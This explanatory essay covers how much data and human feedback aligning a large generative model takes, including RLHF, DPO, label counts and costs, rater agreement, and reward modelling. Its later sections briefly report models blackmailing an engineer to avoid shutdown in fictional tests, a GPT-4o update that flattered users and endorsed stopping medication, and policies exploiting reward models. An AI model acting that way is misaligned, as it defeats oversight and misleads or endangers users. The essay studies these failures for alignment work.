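# How much data and feedback it takes to align a large generative model to a chosen set of values

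## What it takes to give a model a chosen set of values

A large generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material on request. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of existing text, which teaches it language and facts but leaves open how it should behave. Aligning the model to a chosen set of values means training it further until its behaviour follows those values, which might include telling the truth, protecting private information or declining to help with a crime. The original text expresses many values and does not indicate which ones the developer has chosen, so the developer has to supply that information. It comes from people who write or judge responses, from written principles, from other models' judgements, and from documents the developer produces for the purpose. The amount ranges from thousands of examples to hundreds of millions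 of words.

### From base model to assistant

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes them in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, and Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection first trained Beam to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across 23.8 trillion tokens of text. A model that has finished this stage but has not yet been trained on how to behave is called a base model.

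A base model continues text and answers questions only by accident. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone post-training (all the behaviour-shaping training that follows the base model), gave Bush's name and his years in office, then stopped.

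In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the sequence of post-training steps that became standard, and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that the developer wants the model to imitate. This fine-tuning is ordinary next-token training on only these examples. OpenAI's 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

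Next came comparisons, which are judgements that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Making a comparison takes less work than writing a good response, and it also gives the model an example of what to avoid. The developer uses comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response in place of the human judges. Its scores are accurate to the extent that the difference between two of them predicts which response people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step.

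In the last step, the model writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 in this case, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation will produce responses that exploit its flaws, so developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

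Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This is simpler, but it makes the result depend more on the original data. In RLHF the model keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score, whereas DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs. If that set contains no good response to some kind of request, DPO has no good example to learn from. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain this in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training examples represent what the model will meet or produce. They argue that methods using a fixed set need coverage of the responses any candidate model might give, while methods that generate fresh responses need coverage only of those the best candidate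 would give.

Post-training now combines RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some developers also add midtraining, a stage of training on text that resembles the pretraining data, before any of the steps above. For Beam, Reflection trained one copy of the model for coding and similar work and another for "human values", then merged the two. The rewards for the values copy came from automatic checks, rubrics applied by a judge model, and reward models calibrated to human judgements.

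### Helpfulness, rater preference and stated values

People commonly describe all of this as aligning a model with human values, a phrase that covers three different aims.

One such value is helpfulness, which means the model does the task the user sets. It is fairly easy to get evidence of this because users know whether they got what they asked for. But a purely helpful model would help with anything. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledged that the best behaviour would be a compromise between these, for example when a user wants help with something harmful.

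Another aim is to match what raters prefer, which RLHF does directly. In 2022, OpenAI's labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim that it aligned the model to any broader notion of human values.

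Making a model act on a *stated* set of values is harder. The developer has a document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and wants behaviour that follows from it. The model has to learn what each principle requires in a given case and which one gives way when two conflict. A label that records only which of two responses a rater preferred contains neither. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater choosing between "Take an aspirin", which is more helpful, and "See a doctor", which better follows the principle of referring people to experts. If she picks the second, the training data contains the same label whether she ranks expert referral above helpfulness, thinks aspirin is bad advice for this patient, liked the tone, or clicked without reading.

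Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of responses by which response each principle favours. A pair is a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none opposes it, a conflict if two principles favour different responses, and a case of indifference if no principle favours either. They had GPT-4o judge every pair in two public datasets of human comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, on each of 21 principles separately. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs were conflicts. These are the pairs that could teach a model how to rank its principles, but their labels don't include reasons. Even where the principles agreed, the human raters chose the other response 28.9 per cent of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4 per cent in the other set. Some of this disagreement is surely GPT-4o misjudging, and the raters had never seen the 21 principles, so the figures are not error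 rates. They do suggest that training a model to match human preferences is different from training it to follow a list of principles.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a longer and more careful list of principles cannot close the gap, because every general principle still has to be interpreted in the particular case. The paper also argues that the judgement behind a label, which may sit in the annotators' instructions or in a tie-breaking rule, is often impossible to recover from the label afterwards. This seems right about labels as developers usually collect them. Razeghi recommends recording the reasons too, which makes the problem less of an obstacle but adds to the cost of labelling.

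Reflection's principles include accuracy, and "calibrated confidence" is part of it. To train Beam to follow this principle, the team had to choose rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and 0.5 for declining to answer. With those rewards, answering earns more on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above one half. A developer of medical software might publish the same principle but prefer a threshold of nine in ten, and would then set the reward for declining at 0.9.

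### The inputs and how to count them

Five kinds of input can carry information about values.

| Input | Unit of count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Prompt–response examples, or tokens | Why this response and not another |
| Comparisons | Pairs of responses, or prompts with ranked responses | Which principle decided the judgement |
| Written principles | Principles, or words of specification | How to apply them, and which one yields |
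| Documents | Tokens | Whether behaviour will follow the text |
| Production feedback | User choices, ratings or conversations | Whether users' wishes match the specification |

Written principles contain very little text and mostly affect a model through the other inputs, for instance when a model judges responses against them, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Documents are the largest input by volume. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes experiments that expanded a short specification of a fact, rule or motivation into a synthetic corpus, then trained models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning.

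Production feedback is what a developer gathers from actual use. Askell and colleagues showed people two responses and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying earlier versions of the model, with at most 200 prompts per user. Such data is the best guide to what people ask, but users have no reason to consult the specification before giving feedback.

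The units do not convert neatly into one another. A labeller who ranks four responses to one prompt produces six comparisons, so 33,000 prompts can yield many more than 33,000 comparisons. Demonstrations can be counted by example or by token, and both are fair measures of how much safety data there was. In the mixture for Beam's values copy, the safety examples made up 1.62 per cent of the demonstrations but only 0.18 per cent of the tokens, because refusals and similar replies are short.

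### A developer with twenty principles

A developer might write a specification with twenty principles, including accuracy, privacy, following the user's instructions, and referring medical questions to experts. Some of these principles conflict, and twenty principles make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. What a principle requires can also depend on how the model is used. A detail that breaches privacy in a summary of a medical file may be harmless in a short story. Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts into ten categories of use, from generation (45.6 per cent) and open question answering (12.4 per cent) down to extracting information from a text (1.9 per cent). Considering each pair of principles in each of ten categories gives 1,900 cases.

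That count is rough, because it includes many pairs that will rarely conflict and leaves out the 1,140 possible triples. The developer can also reduce it by ranking principles in advance. If a single fixed order settled every conflict, 62 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to determine that order. Sorting the principles into tiers of five, five and ten, with the higher tier always winning, would settle 125 of the 190 pairs and leave 65. Reflection does something like this for Beam: safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant are invariants, accuracy and instruction-following come below them, and helpfulness is a default. Its team still found the principles "often in tension", and kept its training runs short so that people could inspect the results and adjust the trade-offs. A fixed order takes little feedback to specify, but it gives the wrong answer when the right priority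 depends on the situation.

Ordinary use won't supply enough cases to fill the table either. A set of 33,000 prompts with OpenAI's 2022 mix would include about 630 extraction tasks. Buyl and colleagues, working with quite different data, measured conflict rates of up to a fifth. At that rate, the extraction tasks would yield about 125 conflicts across 190 pairs, so most pairs would get one example or none.

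### Feasibility and reliability

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how feasible it is for the developer to collect enough data. The team distilled 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which make 2,145 pairs, and judged that training and testing models on combinations of values would take "prohibitively many" runs. They instead trained on one value at a time, using either 4,000 comparisons for each value or demonstrations from 5,000 synthetic prompts. Six public datasets contained enough comparisons for only 49 of the 66 values. The team chose 4,000 as part of the experimental design, and it shouldn't be taken as a minimum. At that rate, the developer would need 80,000 comparisons for the twenty principles singly, 760,000 for the pairs, and 7.6 million for all 1,900 cases.

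Deciding on the right response is now harder than inventing the situations. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had models write more than 410,000 requests in which the two values conflict. When three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification, any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

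Whether the behaviour holds in situations where the developer collected little or no data is a separate question, and the results are mixed. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and at times instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about misaligned AI. The documents had an effect in settings close to their content, but it tended to disappear after later training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

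How much data a developer needs depends largely on how reliably the model generalizes from its examples. If the model could learn from a few hundred well-chosen conflicts to settle the rest as the specification intends, a small team could do the work in weeks. If every case needs its own examples, the developer must collect something closer to the 7.6 million comparisons, and will still have no examples for situations nobody thought to list.

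## How much human feedback developers collect, and what it costs

Covering twenty principles fully would take 7.6 million comparisons, more than five times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, the largest human collection in the table below. Developers have released assistants trained on far fewer. Hired people supplied the labels for those assistants in 2022, but models generated almost all of at least one large preference set in 2025.

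### Published volumes

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs of responses. Counting pairs exaggerates how much feedback the labellers gave, because pairs from one ranking are closely related. When the team trained the reward model on each pair as a separate example, the model overfitted after a single pass (it fit those examples closely but did worse on new ones), so the team grouped all the pairs from a prompt into one example.

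Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic skipped demonstrations and instead started from a model it had trained to behave as if a long prompt of good examples were always present.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, and added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. Meta had started with millions of demonstrations from third parties, but many were poor, and it got better results from a few thousand written by its own vendors' staff. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because tens of thousands seemed to be enough.

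Most current figures come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples and 259,922 preference pairs for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a fixed rule produced 125,000 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. The rule comes from delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that a model trained this way learns from the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair, so a developer can pair a mediocre response with a worse one. The Olmo team used training on preference pairs to make the model more capable, and such pairs contain little evidence of what people value.

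NVIDIA still relies on human judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public set of 40,476 comparisons, rated by over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs, including 36,000 from that set and 10,000 from its predecessor. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined the same human comparisons with part of another public set, Arena 140K, and some synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that mixture. The data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes newly gathered preferences.

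Arena 140K comes from LMArena (2025), a website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports over 250,000 votes there by February 2026.

| Model or dataset | Date | Parameters | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | up to 175 billion | about 13,000 | 33,000 ranked prompts | about 40 contractors |
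| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 2022 | 52 billion | none | about 162,000 | crowd workers |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | up to 70 billion | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | raters hired through vendors |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | dataset only | none | 40,476 | over 6,400 raters, 3–5 per pair |
| Arena 140K | 2025 | dataset only | none | about 140,000 | visitors to a website |
| Olmo 3 (instruct) | 2025 | 7 billion | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | a fixed rule and GPT-4.1 |
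| compar:IA | 2026 | dataset only | none | over 250,000 | visitors to a website |

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish such counts for their flagship models, and neither Google nor xAI publishes them. So nobody outside these companies knows how many human labels the strongest models have needed. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had the best available models to use instead.

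### How a comparison is made

Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, while most of OpenAI's came from customers. Wang and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of real conversations and sampled them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages. They also told raters to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, and any request for unsafe content, even in fiction. That rule is sensible for a dataset about helpfulness, but a developer whose specification has a principle about referring medical questions to experts will find almost no relevant labels there.

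Next, models write the responses. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and paired responses from different models. Meta used two variants of its own model and varied the randomness of their output so that the responses would differ enough to be worth comparing. It collected labels in weekly batches and drew each batch's responses from the latest version of Llama 2, because a reward model soon loses accuracy on kinds of response it has not seen. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes an extra step in which raters could edit the better response, and the edited version then ranked first.

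The developer's values enter through the instructions that raters read. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, in the hope that many varied judgements would be as useful as fewer, carefully checked ones. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same people could therefore label the same two responses in opposite ways at the two stages. NVIDIA's guidelines run to several pages. Raters score each response for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and the final choice is based on the helpfulness scores. They may use a search engine but not a language model.

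Developers check quality both before and after annotators do the work. OpenAI tested candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts. Anthropic spot-checked its workers' writing, reasoning that people who wrote interesting messages would probably judge well too. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), whose annotators compared pairs of long research reports, flagged and redid any comparison finished in under three minutes.

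Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. If five raters gave 2, 2, 3, −1 and −2, the label would be 2. The two who preferred the first response may have been careless, or they may have cared more about a principle that the others had overlooked, but the procedure discards their ratings either way. This is why some researchers build datasets specifically to preserve disagreement.

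Meta trained its reward model on how strongly raters preferred a response, as well as on which response they chose. The basic training penalty is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as r_c − r_r grows. Meta subtracted a margin from this difference and made the margin larger when the rater had called the chosen response "significantly better", so the reward model had to score those two responses further apart to get the same penalty. Anthropic discarded its weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

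### What the labels cost

Developers rarely publish what they pay. Arena (formerly LMArena) repeats an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, or about $5.64 for each of 1,418,091 comparisons. The estimate is second-hand and dates from 2023, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

The cost of feedback can also be estimated from the time annotators spend. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* encourage annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on an average pair. At that pace, 100,000 pairs would take between 16,700 and 25,000 hours. The hourly rates in the table below, $20 for a crowd worker and $100 for an expert, are round numbers assumed for illustration, and the totals scale with them.

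| Basis | Per comparison | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate for Llama 2 | $5.64 | $564,000 |
| Long reports, one crowd worker at $20 an hour | $3.33–$5.00 | $333,000–$500,000 |
| Long reports, one expert at $100 an hour | $16.67–$25.00 | $1.7–2.5 million |
| Long reports, three experts at $100 an hour | $50–$75 | $5–7.5 million |

The rows based on hourly rates leave out recruitment, vendors' fees and spoiled work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, which raises the cost of each usable judgement by 18 per cent.

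At the Llama 2 price, the developer with twenty principles would pay about $450,000 for 80,000 comparisons on single principles and $43 million for the full set of 7.6 million. If three experts judged each pair, the full set would cost between $380 million and $570 million. A large company could afford $43 million, but I doubt that many would spend ten times as much on labels that become partly outdated when the model changes.

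A preference pair that helps one model may harm another, according to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much each training pair helped or hurt a given model on held-out comparisons. Training on the 50 to 64 per cent of pairs selected to suit the model gave better results than training on all of them, with win rates 13.58 points higher on average. A developer who reuses a public dataset may therefore be training on many pairs that don't help its model.

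Developers can buy fewer labels by first training preference models on public signals of what people approve of. Askell and colleagues did this with signals such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reversals of vandalism on Wikipedia, and their large models then learned more from as few as 500 purpose-made comparisons. The public signals are plentiful, but they reflect the tastes of those sites' users.

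### How often raters agree

Two people who choose between two responses at random will agree half the time. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening did not clearly make labellers more consistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63 per cent of the time, a figure they called poor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that the researchers themselves picked the same response out of four about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38 per cent of the sentiment tasks and 46 per cent of the summaries.

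Later figures are similar. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80 per cent and gives 60 to 75 per cent as the usual range. Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they calculated it after removing outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs.

Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. Agreement fell to 61.7 per cent when they had to give one overall preference, because people weigh the two differently. Asking about each principle separately takes more questions, but it gives more consistent data and leaves the developer to make the trade-off openly.

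People are also inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 per cent, and personal taste matters more in this task than in most. Still, a rater who often changes her own mind is unlikely to agree much more reliably with other people. Most of the inconsistency came from close calls, and the team used only the "much better" judgements to test its models. Meta saw the same pattern in its reward models. On safety comparisons, its safety model predicted the rater's choice 94.3 per cent of the time when the rater had called one response significantly better, and 55.3 per cent when the difference was negligible.

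### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Random disagreement is fairly cheap to fix by having several people rate each pair. If every pair has a correct answer and each rater independently finds it with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². OpenAI's 72.6 per cent agreement rate then implies that a is about 84 per cent. A majority of three such raters would be right about 93 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 97 per cent.

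That result depends on the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Suppose that on some kind of question 60 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. Adding raters then makes the wrong label more likely. One rater gives it 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five gives it 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 gives it 98 per cent of the time. If raters' scores differ from the truth by a shared bias b plus independent errors with variance σ², the average of n scores has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so collecting more scores reduces only the second term.

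Collecting more pairs, instead of more ratings per pair, has the same problem. More comparisons make the reward model better at predicting what raters choose, including flattering answers.

Raters share several well-documented errors. Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, although checking them would have taken seconds. Its preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) made similar errors. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in all three of its confident mistakes, it rated a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In 2023 Anthropic researchers reported that human raters, and the reward models trained on their judgements, sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic responses to truthful ones. Sycophantic responses tell people what they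 want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

Raters also tend to favour long and heavily formatted responses. LMArena estimates how much style contributes to votes, and publishes the length and formatting of each response so that others can correct for them. NVIDIA adjusts its rewards to account for length and adds a bonus for concise answers if their quality is high enough. Such corrections work only for biases that the developer knows about and can measure, and flattery is much harder to measure than length.

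A small workforce introduces its own bias. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80 per cent of the data, so one prolific worker's quirks could appear thousands of times. Ratings also differ between vendors. Wang and colleagues found that raters from Scale AI tended to give strong preferences while those from another vendor, Translated, gave more hedged ones, although the two groups worked on different prompts.

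Model-made labels have biases too, and human raters are evidently not the only source of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after training on its 260,000 preference pairs. Training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate less than training on the delta-learning pairs.

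### Feedback from people using the product

Feedback from users is plentiful and costs the developer very little. Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts, read two responses, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". The 2025 data covers over 100 languages, with slightly more than half the prompts in English. The votes show which responses ordinary people prefer on tasks they care about, which hired raters can only guess at. But voters receive no guidelines, and nobody checks whether they looked anything up. In September 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

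Votes can also depend on what came earlier in a conversation. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and gives them the winning response as context. About 30 per cent of votes come from these later rounds, and including them lowered the scores of every Gemini model. Some Gemini models did better when the earlier response had also come from a Gemini model, so some of the apparent preference for a model may be due to the earlier response it was given.

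A thumbs-up in a chat product contains even less information, because the user sees only one response, with nothing to compare it to. Giving such ratings too much weight can train a model to flatter its users, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. Within days, users reported that the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. It congratulated one user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

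OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy down. It also admitted that it had not tested properly for sycophancy before release and had set aside its own testers' concerns, so better testing might have caught the problem. The ratings do show whether the people who clicked liked the answer at that moment, but someone who has just stopped taking medication may well like being congratulated. A developer whose specification calls for honesty needs other evidence besides such ratings, and needs to give it enough weight.

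Developers also collect human preferences for image models. Pick-a-Pic (2023) contains over half a million comparisons from users of an image-generation web app, and ImageReward (2023) used 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who also rated each image for fit to the prompt, visual quality and harmlessness. People can compare two pictures quickly, so large datasets are easier to collect. However, a single vote doesn't separate how well a picture matches the prompt from how attractive it is, and voters usually can't tell from the pictures whether one depicts a real person without consent.

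### Paying scholars for moral reasoning

Most of this money pays for clicks, sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation. In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes paying scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases. AI companies already pay professionals to produce data on tasks such as using PowerPoint, testingthewaters argues, so they could pay for this too. To produce text faster, people with different ethical positions could play the assistant in long recorded conversations. The author suggests collecting at least two gigabytes, enough for training and a separate test set, and paying well enough that the writers do their best work.

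Two gigabytes of scholars' writing would supply the reasons behind their judgements, which comparisons lack. That is roughly 330 million words of English. If a scholar writes 500 considered words an hour at $100 an hour, the writing would cost $67 million and take about 370 working years. Recording conversations instead might cut both figures by a factor of three or four.

Models can produce feedback data for a tiny fraction of the price of human work, and there is some evidence that they can do it as well or better. When Meta's team compared 180 human-written demonstrations with its fine-tuned model's responses, the model's were often just as good, which is partly why Meta shifted its spending to human comparisons of responses. Models can also outdo crowd workers as judges. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 responses for how well they supported the user's control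 over decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while individual workers scored only 0.320 against the average of the others. Where o3 and the workers differed, the researchers who inspected the cases tended to side with o3.

These results show that models can beat hurried or inexpert people at well-defined tasks, but crowd workers are not the people who would be hired under the proposal. Models and people can also disagree sharply on matters of taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model judge rated one DeepSeek model's writing as psychologically deeper than a second model's in 19 of 20 pairs, while most of the seven human readers preferred the second model's writing overall. Depth and overall preference are different measures, and 20 pairs is a small sample, but a developer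 who had used only the model judge would not have known which writing most readers preferred.

The post also claims, plausibly but without measurements, that model-written documents are less diverse than human ones and share recognisable turns of phrase. But diversity complicates training, because scholars from different traditions often reach different conclusions, and a developer with a chosen set of values has to decide which to train on. The scholars' reasoning might teach a model to notice considerations it would otherwise miss, but it wouldn't settle which should take priority.

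The proposal looks strongest for the test set. If a model writes the training examples, judges them and writes the test, its blind spots will go unnoticed at every stage. If five scholars each wrote 1,000 words on each of 1,000 hard cases, the test would take about 10,000 hours at the same writing speed. At $100 an hour, that is $1 million, less than the table's lowest figure for 100,000 comparisons by a single expert.

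## What more preference comparisons buy

In theory and in experiments, more preference comparisons keep improving the model, but each doubling adds less than the one before. The benefit also depends on what the comparisons are about and how much the developer lets training change the model.

### From choices to rewards

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward, a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

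P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response is preferred half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful.

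Nobody observes the rewards directly, so the developer fits a reward model, adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. If the model scores the two equally, the total loss is 6.93. If it scores A 3 points above B, the loss rises to 9.49, because the three votes for B become very improbable. The loss is lowest, at 6.11, when A's score is higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85, which gives A a predicted 70 per cent chance of winning.

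Suppose that seven raters out of ten also prefer B to C. The fitted gap between B and C is again 0.85, which puts A about 1.69 above C. The model predicts that 84 per cent of raters would choose A over C, although nobody has compared them. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, but a reward model can place all the responses on one scale using comparisons of only a small fraction of those pairs.

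This efficiency depends on people's preferences fitting on a single scale. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. One could easily arise under a specification with twenty principles, if honesty decides one comparison and privacy the next. Later sections cover two other difficulties: raters can hold different values, and preferences can be so one-sided that the best-fitting gap between scores is infinite.

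### Accuracy and coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how quickly the fit improves with more data. They describe each response by d numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features could be the activity in the last internal layer before the output. Fitting the reward model then means finding d weights. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

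error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C depends on how large rewards can get but not on n or d. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A model with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Greater confidence costs little by comparison: going from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises log(1/δ) from 3 to 7, which is negligible next to thousands of features.

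In this formula, "error" means the typical mistake in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The guarantee therefore applies to pairs like the ones people judged. If no pair in the dataset has one response that reveals private information and one that doesn't, the model can give privacy any weight without increasing this error.

Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which the gap in coverage ruins the result. The example is purely numerical, but it can be read as a choice between four replies. Each reply is either friendly or plain, and either reveals a private detail or keeps it secret. Revealing the detail subtracts 1 point and friendliness adds 0.1, so the best reply is friendly and discreet. Raters compare the two revealing replies, which differ only in tone, n − 1 times, and compare the plain revealing reply with the plain discreet one once.

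With a reward gap of 1, that single privacy comparison favours the wrong reply 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the fitted model gives replies a higher score for revealing the detail, and a policy (in practice, the language model being trained) that picks the highest-scoring reply will reveal it. A million more comparisons of tone would not correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues proved that the policy's expected reward stays at least 0.1 below the best possible, however large n is.

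Their remedy, pessimism, is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. The revealing replies then no longer score highest, because only one comparison supports them, and the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The usual practice of limiting how far a model may drift from its starting point is a rough version of the same idea, since it keeps the model near responses that the data is more likely to cover. Pessimism still needs comparisons that bear on the best response, and the less the data covers that response, the larger the shortfall the proof allows.

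Developers usually train a reward model's features as well as its weights, so real reward models are not weighted sums of fixed features. For such nonlinear rewards, the error bound in the same paper contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and Zhu and colleagues left open whether anyone could remove it. The square-root rule is best treated as a guide to how a well-behaved reward model improves.

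OpenAI split its labellers' rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. The paper also shows that this approach converges on the right weights, but that with enough data, fitting each whole ranking at once gives more accurate weights from the same labels.

### Over-optimisation

When a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model, its true quality at first rises with its score, then levels off and may eventually fall, a pattern called over-optimisation.

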